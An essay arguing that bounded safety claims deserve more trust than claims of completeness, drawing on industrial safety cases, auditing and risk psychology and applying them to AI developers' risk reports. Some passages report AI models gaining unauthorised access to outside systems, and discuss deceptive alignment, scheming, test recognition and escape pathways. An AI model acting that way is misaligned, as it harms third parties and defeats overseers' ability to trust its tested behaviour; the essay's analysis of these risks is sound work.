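# Claims of completeness in safety arguments: why they earn less trust than bounded claims, and how AI developers should state the limits of their assurance

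## Safety cases, tests and the claims AI developers make from them

A safety case is a document in which the people responsible for a system use evidence to argue, step by step, that it is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have recently begun to write similar documents. Many of these documents contain a claim of completeness, such as that the engineers found every hazard or that the testers tried every behaviour that matters. The claim is often unstated, although much of the case depends on it.

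### The parts of a safety case

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides a case into claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system that the case's author wants the reader to accept, for instance that a reactor will shut down if it loses coolant. Evidence is material that bears on the claim, such as test results, design analyses and operating records. The argument explains why this evidence is enough to support the claim. Few interesting claims rest directly on a test result, so the author keeps breaking large claims into smaller ones until each can be supported directly by evidence.

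*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) treats scope, the conditions under which the argument holds, as a further component of a safety case. ("Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models.) A safety case for a drug pump on a hospital ward gives no assurance about the same pump in a moving ambulance unless the author extends the argument to cover it.

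*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives an example argument whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two claims support it, each about one dangerous event. The first is that the developer has controlled the model's ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is that the developer has controlled deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while it pursues other aims. Each of these claims is divided into controls during development, at deployment and after release, with evidence for each control. A reader can check every step from the evidence up to the top claim. The last step, from two controlled events to no catastrophe, works only if no other event could cause one, and Feakins and colleagues offer their two only as illustrations.

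Arguments of this sort are inductive, meaning that their premises strongly support the conclusion without proving it. Rushby points out that early writers of structured cases knew this. Nobody can test every path through software of even moderate size or know everything about the environment in which it will run.

### Why dangerous industries adopted them

Under older methods of assurance, engineers investigated an accident, wrote rules to prevent another like it, and checked that everyone followed the rules. The American boiler code, first issued in complete form in 1914, has grown in this way to more than 16,000 pages. The method works well for systems that resemble their predecessors, but it does little to anticipate new ways of failing.

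In Britain a series of accidents pushed regulators towards safety cases. The nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to the operator. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, offshore operators were still working under an older permit system. The public inquiry recommended replacing it with safety cases. The railways also adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988. The most recent addition is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower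 fire killed 72 people in 2017.

Safety cases existed before they included an explicit argument. In the late 1970s, British engineers were preparing a case for an American reactor design in which computers performed more of the functions, including emergency shutdown. They had no good way to fit computers into the usual narrative about a plant and its design. According to Rushby, they solved this by requiring an argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals.

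It is unclear whether safety cases have made people safer. Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change to safety cases. This before-and-after figure has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes on the platforms in those years. Habli and colleagues, who advocate the method, concede that industries have adopted it because it looks sensible, not because there is conclusive evidence that it works. They also recall the Royal Air Force Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The review of that loss highlighted how a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety.

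### Finding the hazards

Someone has to list the hazards before anyone can argue that they are under control. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Feakins and colleagues follow the international standards in defining risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

One common technique is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team examines the design one part at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to what should happen there. For coolant flow, "no" means a loss of coolant, and the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would stop it.

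In a fault tree, the analyst works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event, such as an overflowing tank, back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The tree shows which failures must occur together and which are enough alone. Given a probability for each basic failure, the analyst can often calculate the probability of the unwanted event. With either technique, the resulting list depends on what the people doing the analysis think of.

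### How AI developers took up the method

AI developers started with tests. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often in dangerous areas such as breaking into computer networks or planning the production of a pathogen. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, the tests and the safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, after outside experts had red-teamed the model.

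Test results alone do not tell a company when to stop, so developers next wrote safety frameworks. These are company-wide policies that name thresholds of dangerous capability and describe the protections that a model beyond them would need. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. By late 2024, Buhl and colleagues counted four companies with a published framework and sixteen that had committed to publish one. They also noted that a company can follow its own framework fully without explaining why doing so makes a particular model safe enough. A safety case is meant to provide that explanation. The British government's AI safety institute made safety cases part of its research agenda in 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their frameworks.

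Successive versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) show the change. In version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic replaced preset evaluations with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, and named safety case methods as an inspiration. Version 3.0, of February 2026, was a complete rewrite. In version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic explains that it no longer lists specific controls for future capability levels because it found such lists "overly rigid". The policy instead asks for "a strong argument", for example that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely.

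This shift looks much like the one Robens proposed in 1972, from prescribed methods to goals. But Robens had a regulator in mind, and Anthropic's policy is voluntary. The policy recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument, but Anthropic does not promise to do so alone. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate.

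Anthropic's Risk Reports, which set out its reasoning, are the closest thing it publishes to a safety case. According to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a Risk Report every three to six months. A Risk Report covers many models and must end with an overall assessment of risk, including whether the benefits justify it.

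Buhl and colleagues describe broadly three ways developers can argue that a model is safe enough. The simplest is to argue that the model could not cause the harm even if it or its user tried, using capability evaluations as evidence. In their illustrative sketch, a risk becomes unacceptable once the yearly chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths reaches one in ten million, and the developer argues that the model falls short of every capability such an event would need. This argument becomes harder to make as AI advances. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

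Once a model does have the ability, the developer can argue that safeguards would stop the harm. Filters block dangerous requests, access rules limit who may use the model, and monitoring catches misuse that gets past them. The evidence for this argument comes largely from red-teaming. Anthropic pays outsiders who find "jailbreaks", techniques for getting past its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also reports that the company has built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the outsiders' collective findings. Beating several hundred bounty hunters is a real achievement, but the comparison doesn't show how many jailbreaks both sides missed.

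The remaining argument is that the developer can trust the model not to use its abilities for harm. It rests on how the model behaves across many tests and on what the developer knows about its training. It is the hardest of the three to support, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested.

In practice, developers combine these arguments. In a 2025 pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reviewed capabilities, behaviour and safeguards together and put the risk of sabotage at "very low, but not completely negligible". The company was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It did not consider those two points sufficient on their own, and also examined the individual routes to harm.

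Feakins and colleagues object to the way AI developers have borrowed the method. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because its prototypes did not crash. Much of the AI literature, by contrast, presents a finished model as safe because its developer looked for problems and found none. This contrast may be slightly overstated, since Anthropic's recent reports also discuss training. Where the objection does apply, the safety claim depends entirely on how thoroughly the developer looked.

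### Where "all" enters

Rushby observes that assurance, taken to its limit, would mean thinking of every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong. These are "potentially infinite spaces", and engineers have finite resources to explore them. A drug pump's stated use narrows the space considerably, but many people can use a general-purpose model for almost any task, so the scope of its safety case excludes very little.

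The easiest completeness claim to spot is that all risks have been identified. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models that act on aims their developer did not intend. It examines eight pathways by which such a model could cause a catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and escape from the company's control, and argues in a series of numbered claims that the risk is low. Claim 7 is headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". Without it, the other claims would show at most that these eight pathways carry little risk.

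A search for incidents can lead a developer to claim "all behaviours tested". On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pressed the company to say whether it could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

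Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January. A claim that the scan had found every incident would therefore have been false. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of these, Claude reviewed them, and the company found no further case of similar or worse severity. That is much better evidence than the first scan gave. But the transcripts were a finite record that the company already held, and its first search still missed part of it. No such record exists of what a model would do under every prompt it might receive.

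The claim that all doubts have been answered tends to appear at the moment of approval. Anthropic does not make this claim in its August report, and it lists limitations, including that models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Yet a reader who sees only the decision to go ahead may suppose that every objection was answered. Outside review can correct this only as far as the reviewers' access allows. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. They therefore could not settle any doubt that required the underlying transcripts.

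## What a completeness claim says and how a bounded claim differs

Suppose an AI developer publishes this sentence about a new model: "We have identified all severe risks and tested all dangerous behaviours." Both halves of the sentence are completeness claims. A reader cannot check either one, because the developer has not supplied a list of severe risks or dangerous behaviours to compare its work with.

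### The two definitions

A completeness claim has the form "we have found every relevant x", where "found" may instead be "tested" or "answered". The difficulty is that nobody has listed the relevant x or given a rule for deciding whether a new candidate is one of them. Feakins and colleagues point out that, for the most capable AI models, it is still unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify and who should decide.

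A bounded claim names the set it covers, the method of examination, the level of confidence, the version of the system and the period for which the claim holds. An invented example might read:

"On 3 March we gave version 2.1 of the model each of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of adversarial prompts, and our scoring rule flagged no reply as harmful. We are 95% confident that the model would reply harmfully to fewer than 0.57% of prompts drawn in the same way. This bound holds until we change the model or its safeguards."

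Kaur (2026) calculates this percentage for no failures in 520 independent trials in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A sceptical reader can challenge the claim in several specific ways, such as running the prompts again or disputing the scoring rule.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard for the vocabulary of assurance, defines every claim in similar terms, as a true-or-false statement that limits the value of an "unambiguously defined property" and the uncertainty about that value, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. By this definition, the invented developer has not yet made a claim, because "severe" and "dangerous" are ambiguous. The standard does not require a claim to include the method, but a claim that contains a word like "tested" should include it, because "tested" can mean anything from one prompt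 to a month of expert attacks.

A version number may not be enough to identify the system either. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a safety case should state what is inside the assured boundary, what belongs to the environment and what is out of scope. It should also record how the system can change during the period the claim covers. A company may change the risk considerably without retraining its model if it gives the model new permissions or relaxes human oversight of it.

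The word "all" doesn't reliably mark a completeness claim. "We ran all 520 prompts" is a bounded claim, while "we have identified the severe risks" is a completeness claim without the word. A bounded claim can also be worth very little, as when a developer tries ten easy prompts and reports exactly that.

### Risks, behaviours and doubts

Three things in a safety argument can be complete or incomplete: the list of risks, the set of behaviours tested, and the list of doubts about the argument itself.

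*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) treats a risk analysis as a table of scenarios in which something goes wrong, each with a probability and a consequence. A scenario missing from the table adds nothing to the calculated risk, however bad it would be.

Behaviours are what the system does, so testers cannot choose them directly. They choose inputs and settings and see which behaviours result. Kaur notes that the rate of harm they observe depends on the model, but also on how they elicit the harm, how they score it, which threat they consider and how they sample. Changing any of these test choices can change the rate even if the model stays the same. A complete set of tests would therefore have to cover much more than a complete list of prompts.

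Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, distinguishes hazards, which threaten the system, from defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step in the argument if true. One of Rushby's examples is that the testers may have tested different software from the software in use. Rushby uses a story from the philosopher Bertrand Russell to show that such a doubt can matter even when nothing has gone wrong. Alice looks at a clock, sees two o'clock and believes it. It is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true, but she was wrong to rely on it without asking whether the clock worked.

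A similar doubt came up in an outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). One step in the argument was that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause such harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) counters this with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a single faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without anyone having to hide anything. The outage is not evidence about what Gemini can do, but it weakens the inference from "not stealthy enough" to "cannot cause severe harm".

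Answering every doubt is the most demanding of these three kinds of completeness because it includes the other two. Doubts about the argument include whether the list is missing a risk and whether the tests missed a behaviour, so a developer who claims to have answered every doubt also claims that the list and the tests are complete.

### Claims that are easily mistaken for completeness claims

"We tested all 12 categories of our policy" is complete relative to a named list, and anyone with the policy can count the categories. The engineer Peter Ladkin has long argued that safety analysts should aim for this kind of completeness. In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) asks, "Have you thought of everything?" and "If yes, how do you know?" Analysts cannot answer these questions with HAZOP, the guide-word technique, alone. Ladkin's remedy is for them to list every object in a description of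 the system, with its properties and its relations to the other objects, and then work through the hazards that this vocabulary can express.

Ladkin's group had earlier used a related idea on a mobile-phone protocol. They began with a description so simple that it was almost obviously correct: messages leave a queue in the order they entered it. They added detail in small steps and proved, over about 100 pages, that each version was faithful to the one before. Anyone worried about a missing requirement then needed to examine only the first, short description.

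In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) argues that completeness is possible, contrary to the common view. Analysts can state an objective criterion, show that they have found every hazard that falls under it, and then ask what the criterion leaves out. Ladkin says that this works, though he is a practitioner describing his own method. His post also shows why the last step is needed. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson used formal analysis to show that a hazard analysis in a book by Nancy Leveson was incomplete. Jan Sanders then applied Ladkin's method to the same example and found features that Jackson had also missed.

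The 12 policy categories leave a further gap, because each covers an unlimited number of possible requests. The developer may have tested every category without coming close to testing every request in any of them.

An analyst can also make a list of scenarios complete by definition. Critics of a well-known American study of reactor accidents objected that any list of scenarios is finite while the real list is infinite. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the analyst can add a category called "other" for everything not listed elsewhere, which makes the list "logically complete". They defend this as slightly more than a trick, because the analyst must then say how probable "other" is. But the analyst still would not be justified in writing "we have identified all risks", because nobody has identified what is in that category.

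A completeness claim is much stronger when testers can check every case in a finite set. Suppose a program reads four on/off switches to decide whether to light a lamp, and a tester runs all 2⁴ = 16 possible settings. "We tested every possible input" is then both a bounded claim and a complete one. The claim still depends on the tester knowing the right answer for each setting and on the tested program being the one in use. If the program remembers earlier inputs, the tester would also have to try sequences of settings.

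Passing every item of a public benchmark shows less than passing all 16 settings. The 16 settings are everything the program can ever receive, whereas a model can receive many requests outside the benchmark's 520 prompts. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the benchmark prompts to users' requests, a clean result on the benchmark places no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use. The harm might come entirely from a kind of request that is very rare in the benchmark and very common among users. Kaur also compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries were ordinary traffic, though, and the benchmarks might resemble real attacks more closely.

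"No evidence of harm was found" differs from all of these because it describes a search and makes no claim about every x. It would be true even if nobody had looked, and its value depends on what the search could have found. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) use paraphrased test questions to audit benchmark scores for contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the test questions in training. When they planted contamination, the audit missed a substantial share of its effect, and a developer could also pass the audit by training on paraphrases. They therefore warn against quoting a clean result as proof that a model is uncontaminated.

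The European Union's AI Act requires risk management for the systems it classes as high-risk, including analysis of "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks". This sets a standard of diligence, though it resembles a completeness claim in that nobody has listed these risks either. A court or regulator can judge whether a competent developer should have foreseen a given risk, but a developer could meet the standard in full and still cause a disaster that no reasonable person had foreseen. The law seems to allow for this. The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes a continuous process that the developer must regularly review and update, which would make little sense if the first list were final.

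### When the scope is missing or too wide

Some reports call their testing "comprehensive" without saying what it fully covers. The writer might mean that it covers all the risks, all the behaviours or all the doubts, or only that the report is long. No finding could show such a statement to be false, so it is hard to call it a claim. It is still sensible to read it as a completeness claim until the writer names the set it covers, because most readers will.

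A claim can also state a scope too vaguely to limit it much. The DeepMind safety case named a model, a type of harm and a setting, "internal deployment". The external reviewers still found its top-level claim "very broad" and had to guess at much of what it meant. They could not tell whether "model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal" meant a research team or all of Google, with roughly 185,000 employees and products like Search and Android. They were also unsure whether the case covered a human misusing a scheming model.

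The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident. Besides CrowdStrike, they cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty code deployment. That loss is below their threshold, and whether it counts against DeepMind's argument depends on a definition DeepMind never gave. The reviewers do praise the case as more explicit than most public justifications, and they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for a real deployment decision.

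A practical way to test whether a claim has a clear scope is to look for a plausible accident that would fall outside it and so leave it true. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a sample claim that passes: "AI System X is acceptably safe for document summarisation within approved enterprise environments." If the system wrote faulty medical software that caused an accident, the claim could still be true. "Acceptably safe" is vague, but the paper treats the sentence as a placeholder for more specific claims. Another sample claim compares a system with an older version "on relevant misuse benchmarks", and its scope is unclear until someone names the benchmarks.

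### Reading the developer's sentence

Before believing that the invented developer has "identified all severe risks", a reader would need answers to these questions:

- How much harm counts as severe, in deaths or in money?
- Which system did the developer examine, and did that include its tools, memory and filters?
- Who will use it, and for what?
- How did the team search for risks, who took part, and why did they stop?
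- Did they consider combinations, such as a malicious user working with a model that has aims of its own?
- Which types of risk did they leave uninvestigated? Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, held that an analyst should know this as well as what the analysis found.
- What change to the model or its use would reopen the list?

The claim to have "tested all dangerous behaviours" needs a different set:

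- Which behaviours did the developer list, and did it derive them from the list of risks? If so, a missing risk probably means missing tests.
- What counts as one test, and how many did each behaviour get?
- Who or what judged the replies, and by what rule?
- Would the same tests have caught a model already known to behave dangerously?
- Did the testers use the version and safeguards that the public will get?
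- What were the results? The developer wrote only "tested", which would be true even if the model had failed every time.

The meaning of a published number can depend on what counts as one test. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but counted prompts. Users receive responses, and readers cannot tell from the published figures what share of those were harmful.

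The hypothetical developer makes no claim about doubts. Even with good answers to every question above, a reader could still ask whether the model had recognised the tests as tests.

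## Why completeness claims deserve less trust: the argument and the objections

The invented developer could have written less. It could have said that it had examined eight named risks and found each one under control, without adding that there are no others. The argument for trusting the shorter statement more has five premises:

1. Adding "and nothing else matters" to a claim can never raise its probability, and will usually lower it.
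2. A list cannot show what is missing from it, so evidence of completeness has to come from outside the list.
3. One serious omission makes the claim false, but omissions often come to light only after an accident, so authors get little correction.
4. Authors see their own gaps poorly, and often gain from not seeing them.
5. The chance that a safety argument is flawed sets a floor under the risk, however small the figure that the argument produces.

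All five are open to objections, and some of them need narrowing.

### Adding "and nothing else matters"

Let L be the claim that the listed risks are under control, and N the claim that no other risk matters. The probability of both is P(L) × P(N given L). The second factor cannot exceed one, so the product cannot exceed P(L). A reader who is 95% sure of L, and 80% sure of N given L, should be 76% sure of both. The 19-point difference between 95% and 76% is the probability that the listed risks are under control but some other risk matters.

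People sometimes break this rule by judging a combined claim more likely than one of its parts, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains the fallacy as ordinary probabilistic reasoning disturbed by random error. When the combined claim is almost as likely as the part, the error can make the combined claim seem more likely. The mistake should be most common when one part is unlikely and the other is very likely. A reader might make this mistake when a doubtful safety claim is followed by a plausible assurance of thoroughness.

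The rule only compares a claim with a longer version of the same claim, however, so a completeness claim can still be more probable than a bounded claim about something else. For example, "This program handles all 16 switch settings correctly" may well be more probable than a bounded claim about a language model's rate of harmful replies.

A more basic objection is that making a claim more useful can also make it less probable. A forecast of rain in Leeds at three o'clock tomorrow is less probable than a forecast of rain somewhere in England this month, but much more helpful. The philosopher Karl Popper made a related point when he valued bold scientific theories because they rule out more, which gives critics more chances to refute them. On this view, "we have identified all severe risks" is a good claim to make because a single counterexample would refute it.

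But a claim can be bold without being unbounded. "Fewer than one reply in 10,000 will be harmful, in any of these 40 languages" is bold, and a critic knows how to attack it. The invented developer never defined "severe", so it can answer a critic who points out a missing risk by saying that the risk was not severe. Scientists can also drop a refuted theory with little harm, whereas a safety claim may be refuted by an accident. The objection supports precise, ambitious claims, but it gives little support to vague ones.

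### Evidence from outside the list

Financial auditors routinely deal with missing items. A company's accounts can be wrong because they include something that does not exist or because they leave out something that does. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the current standard on audit evidence from the board that oversees audits of American public companies, covers these two errors with separate assertions. Management asserts "existence or occurrence", meaning that the company's assets and debts are real and that the recorded transactions happened. It also asserts "completeness", meaning that the accounts include every transaction and account that belongs in them.

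Auditors test these two assertions in opposite directions. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, gives the example of sales. To check that the recorded sales are genuine, the auditor picks entries from the ledger and looks for the matching invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders. To check that no sale is missing, the auditor starts with customer orders and follows them to the ledger. PCAOB's *AU Section 326* (1980), a standard that *AS 1105* has since replaced, describes the general method for testing completeness, which is to start with evidence that an item should be in the accounts and then check whether it is there.

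IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500* (2023) says more bluntly that an auditor would learn nothing relevant about whether a company has understated its debts to suppliers by testing the debts it has recorded. Unrecorded debts will not be among them, however carefully the auditor looks. Under the standard, the auditor should instead examine unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements, later payments and deliveries that match no invoice.

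PCAOB's *The Auditor's Consideration of the Completeness Assertion*, 1986 guidance that no longer applies, held that management's written assurances were not sufficient evidence of completeness, even combined with the auditor's assessment of the company's controls. Under the current standard, questioning the company's staff still does not provide sufficient evidence by itself.

Most of the work in a safety case tests existence. The developer starts with the pathways on its list and shows that each carries little risk. To test completeness, someone would have to start with something outside that list, such as an accident at another company, an attack that an outside red-teamer found, or a list that a second team wrote without seeing the first, and check whether the developer's list already covers it. For the Claude models that gained access to other organisations' systems, the closest equivalent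 to a supplier's statement would be those organisations' security logs.

A list can show its own gaps if there is a rule for what it should contain. If a company numbers its cheques and the record goes from 102 to 104, anyone can see that one is missing. Auditors use the same method when they account for every tag used in a stock count. Without such a rule, a list can look orderly and still lack its most important item. Ladkin's criterion of completeness is an attempt to give hazard analysts a rule of this kind.

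The comparison with auditing also makes the safety analyst's job look easier than it is. An unpaid supplier will send a reminder, but a hazard that has never hurt anyone leaves no record. Auditors have a similar difficulty with businesses that take cash, such as casinos and some charities. According to the 1986 guidance, an auditor may have to rely partly on the company's own controls for such income. Safety reviewers are in much the same position with new kinds of hazard. They can judge how well the team searched, but they have no independent record to compare with the result.

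### Why correction comes late

An engineer who leaves out a hazard may not find out for years, much longer than the few weeks it would probably take a bookkeeper to learn of a missing invoice. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a search routine in the standard Java library that contained a bug for nine years before anyone found it. The bug appeared only in searches of very large lists.

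Sometimes people discover what a safety analysis left out only when an accident happens. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy.

*Facts vs. Fears*, by the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), gives further examples. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, and a single fire damaged all of them because nobody had kept their electrical cables apart. After the Teton Dam collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been absolutely certain they had solved the problems that arose during construction. About one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was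 first filled, yet engineers did not usually calculate a probability of failure.

An author who has missed a rare hazard sees the same thing as an author who has missed nothing, until that hazard causes an accident. Each year without an accident may make both of them more confident.

This premise is too strong if "omission" means any omission, since a forgotten minor risk does not refute a claim about severe ones. Authors can also discover some omissions without a disaster, through near misses, bug bounties and second searches. Anthropic found its fourth incident through a second search. Ord and colleagues suggest that if an analysis also predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, the analyst can compare those predictions with the record. A developer can use this check for jailbreaks, which are common, but it helps much less with a catastrophe that has no smaller version. An author could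 be wrong about such a catastrophe for an entire career without finding out.

### The car that would not start

The best-known evidence that people overlook gaps in a list comes from an experiment that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978 as *Fault Trees*, and that Slovic and colleagues describe in their later paper. One group of students saw a full fault tree of the reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw versions with three of the six named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities, and asked them to estimate how many of every 100 failures to start would fall under each heading.

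Someone who noticed the missing branches would have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". The researchers calculated this share from the answers of people who had seen the full tree. They later repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | People | Branches removed | Put under "other" | Should have put under "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
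| Students | 93 | none | 7.8% | – |
| Students | 29 | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | none | 6.0% | – |
| Mechanics | 16 | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief. Students who saw a tree without those branches added only about six percentage points to "other" and spread the rest among the causes they could see. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26% to 43%. A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely to fail at all, which is more worrying for safety cases.

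Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as lay people, but in their own figures the mechanics did somewhat better than that suggests. The mechanics added to "other" about 16 of the 38 points they should have added, roughly two fifths, while students with the same branches missing added about a sixth of what they should have. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully.

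Researchers have also argued about the cause. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes they cannot see (availability), they may be unsure which heading a cause belongs under (ambiguity), or they may trust the diagram (credibility). If trust is the explanation, the participants' trust was fairly sensible, because diagrams of car trouble usually include the battery. Readers of a professional safety case have the same reason to trust its list, but they would still be wrong to treat its apparent completeness as evidence that nothing is missing.

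A more serious limitation is that the participants judged a list somebody else had written. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the people who read safety cases than about those who write them. It cannot show how many hazards a professional team would miss, but other researchers have measured that directly.

The evidence about authors is less clear. Two engineers asked seven internationally known specialists to predict how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and to give a range with a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it. In 1978, a committee reviewing the US government's study of reactor accidents was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, but could not say by how much.

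Outsiders can easily see gaps that authors leave. Google DeepMind's scheming case concluded that its model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that the argument dealt only with scheming. Read literally, the conclusion also covered a model that had openly learned the wrong goal, and many copies of a model failing in the same way. One review does not prove anything about authors in general.

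Authors may also want a particular answer. Ord and colleagues note that people who hope for a given result while building a model are prone to reach it, and that advocates of a technology hope a risk assessment will find it safe. A developer that finds a new severe risk a week before launch has to delay the launch or justify going ahead. But the developer also knows its system better than anyone else and has a lot to lose from an accident. Those are good reasons to let it search for risks, but weaker reasons to let it decide alone that the search is finished.

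### Staking a reputation

A company that says it has found every severe risk will look foolish, or worse, if it is wrong, so its willingness to make the claim may be evidence that it knows something outsiders do not.

This works only if a false claim hurts the company more than it helps. If omissions come to light years later or not at all, the harm may be too small and distant to deter it. The claim may also be easiest to make for the company that has looked least carefully.

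Even sincerely staking something on a claim shows only that the speaker is confident. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more frequent and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, and when they gave odds of a million to 1 or more, they were right 90% of the time.

The researchers then asked people to bet on their answers. Participants would pay a dollar for every wrong answer that they had given odds of at least 50 to 1 of being right. For each answer given those odds, right or wrong, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white and 2 red chips, and pay a dollar if it was red. Anyone whose odds were accurate would come out ahead. Most people were eager to play, and they lost so much that the researchers gave the money back afterwards. These people believed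 their answers, but anyone who took their willingness to bet as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

A reputation is better evidence when the speaker has made many similar claims that others could check, as weather forecasters have. Developers who claim to have found every catastrophic risk have no such record, and it is hard to see how they could get one.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

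Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The reader wants the probability of catastrophe, full stop. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". The report supplies P(X|A), and the reader has to estimate the rest. Imagine that the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, and that the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is 1 in 1,000. The total is

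10⁻⁹ × 0.9999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

or about 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report's authors refined their work until the stated risk was one in a trillion, the total would still be about 1 in 10 million. That is the floor, and only a smaller chance of a flaw, or a smaller risk in the event of one, can lower it.

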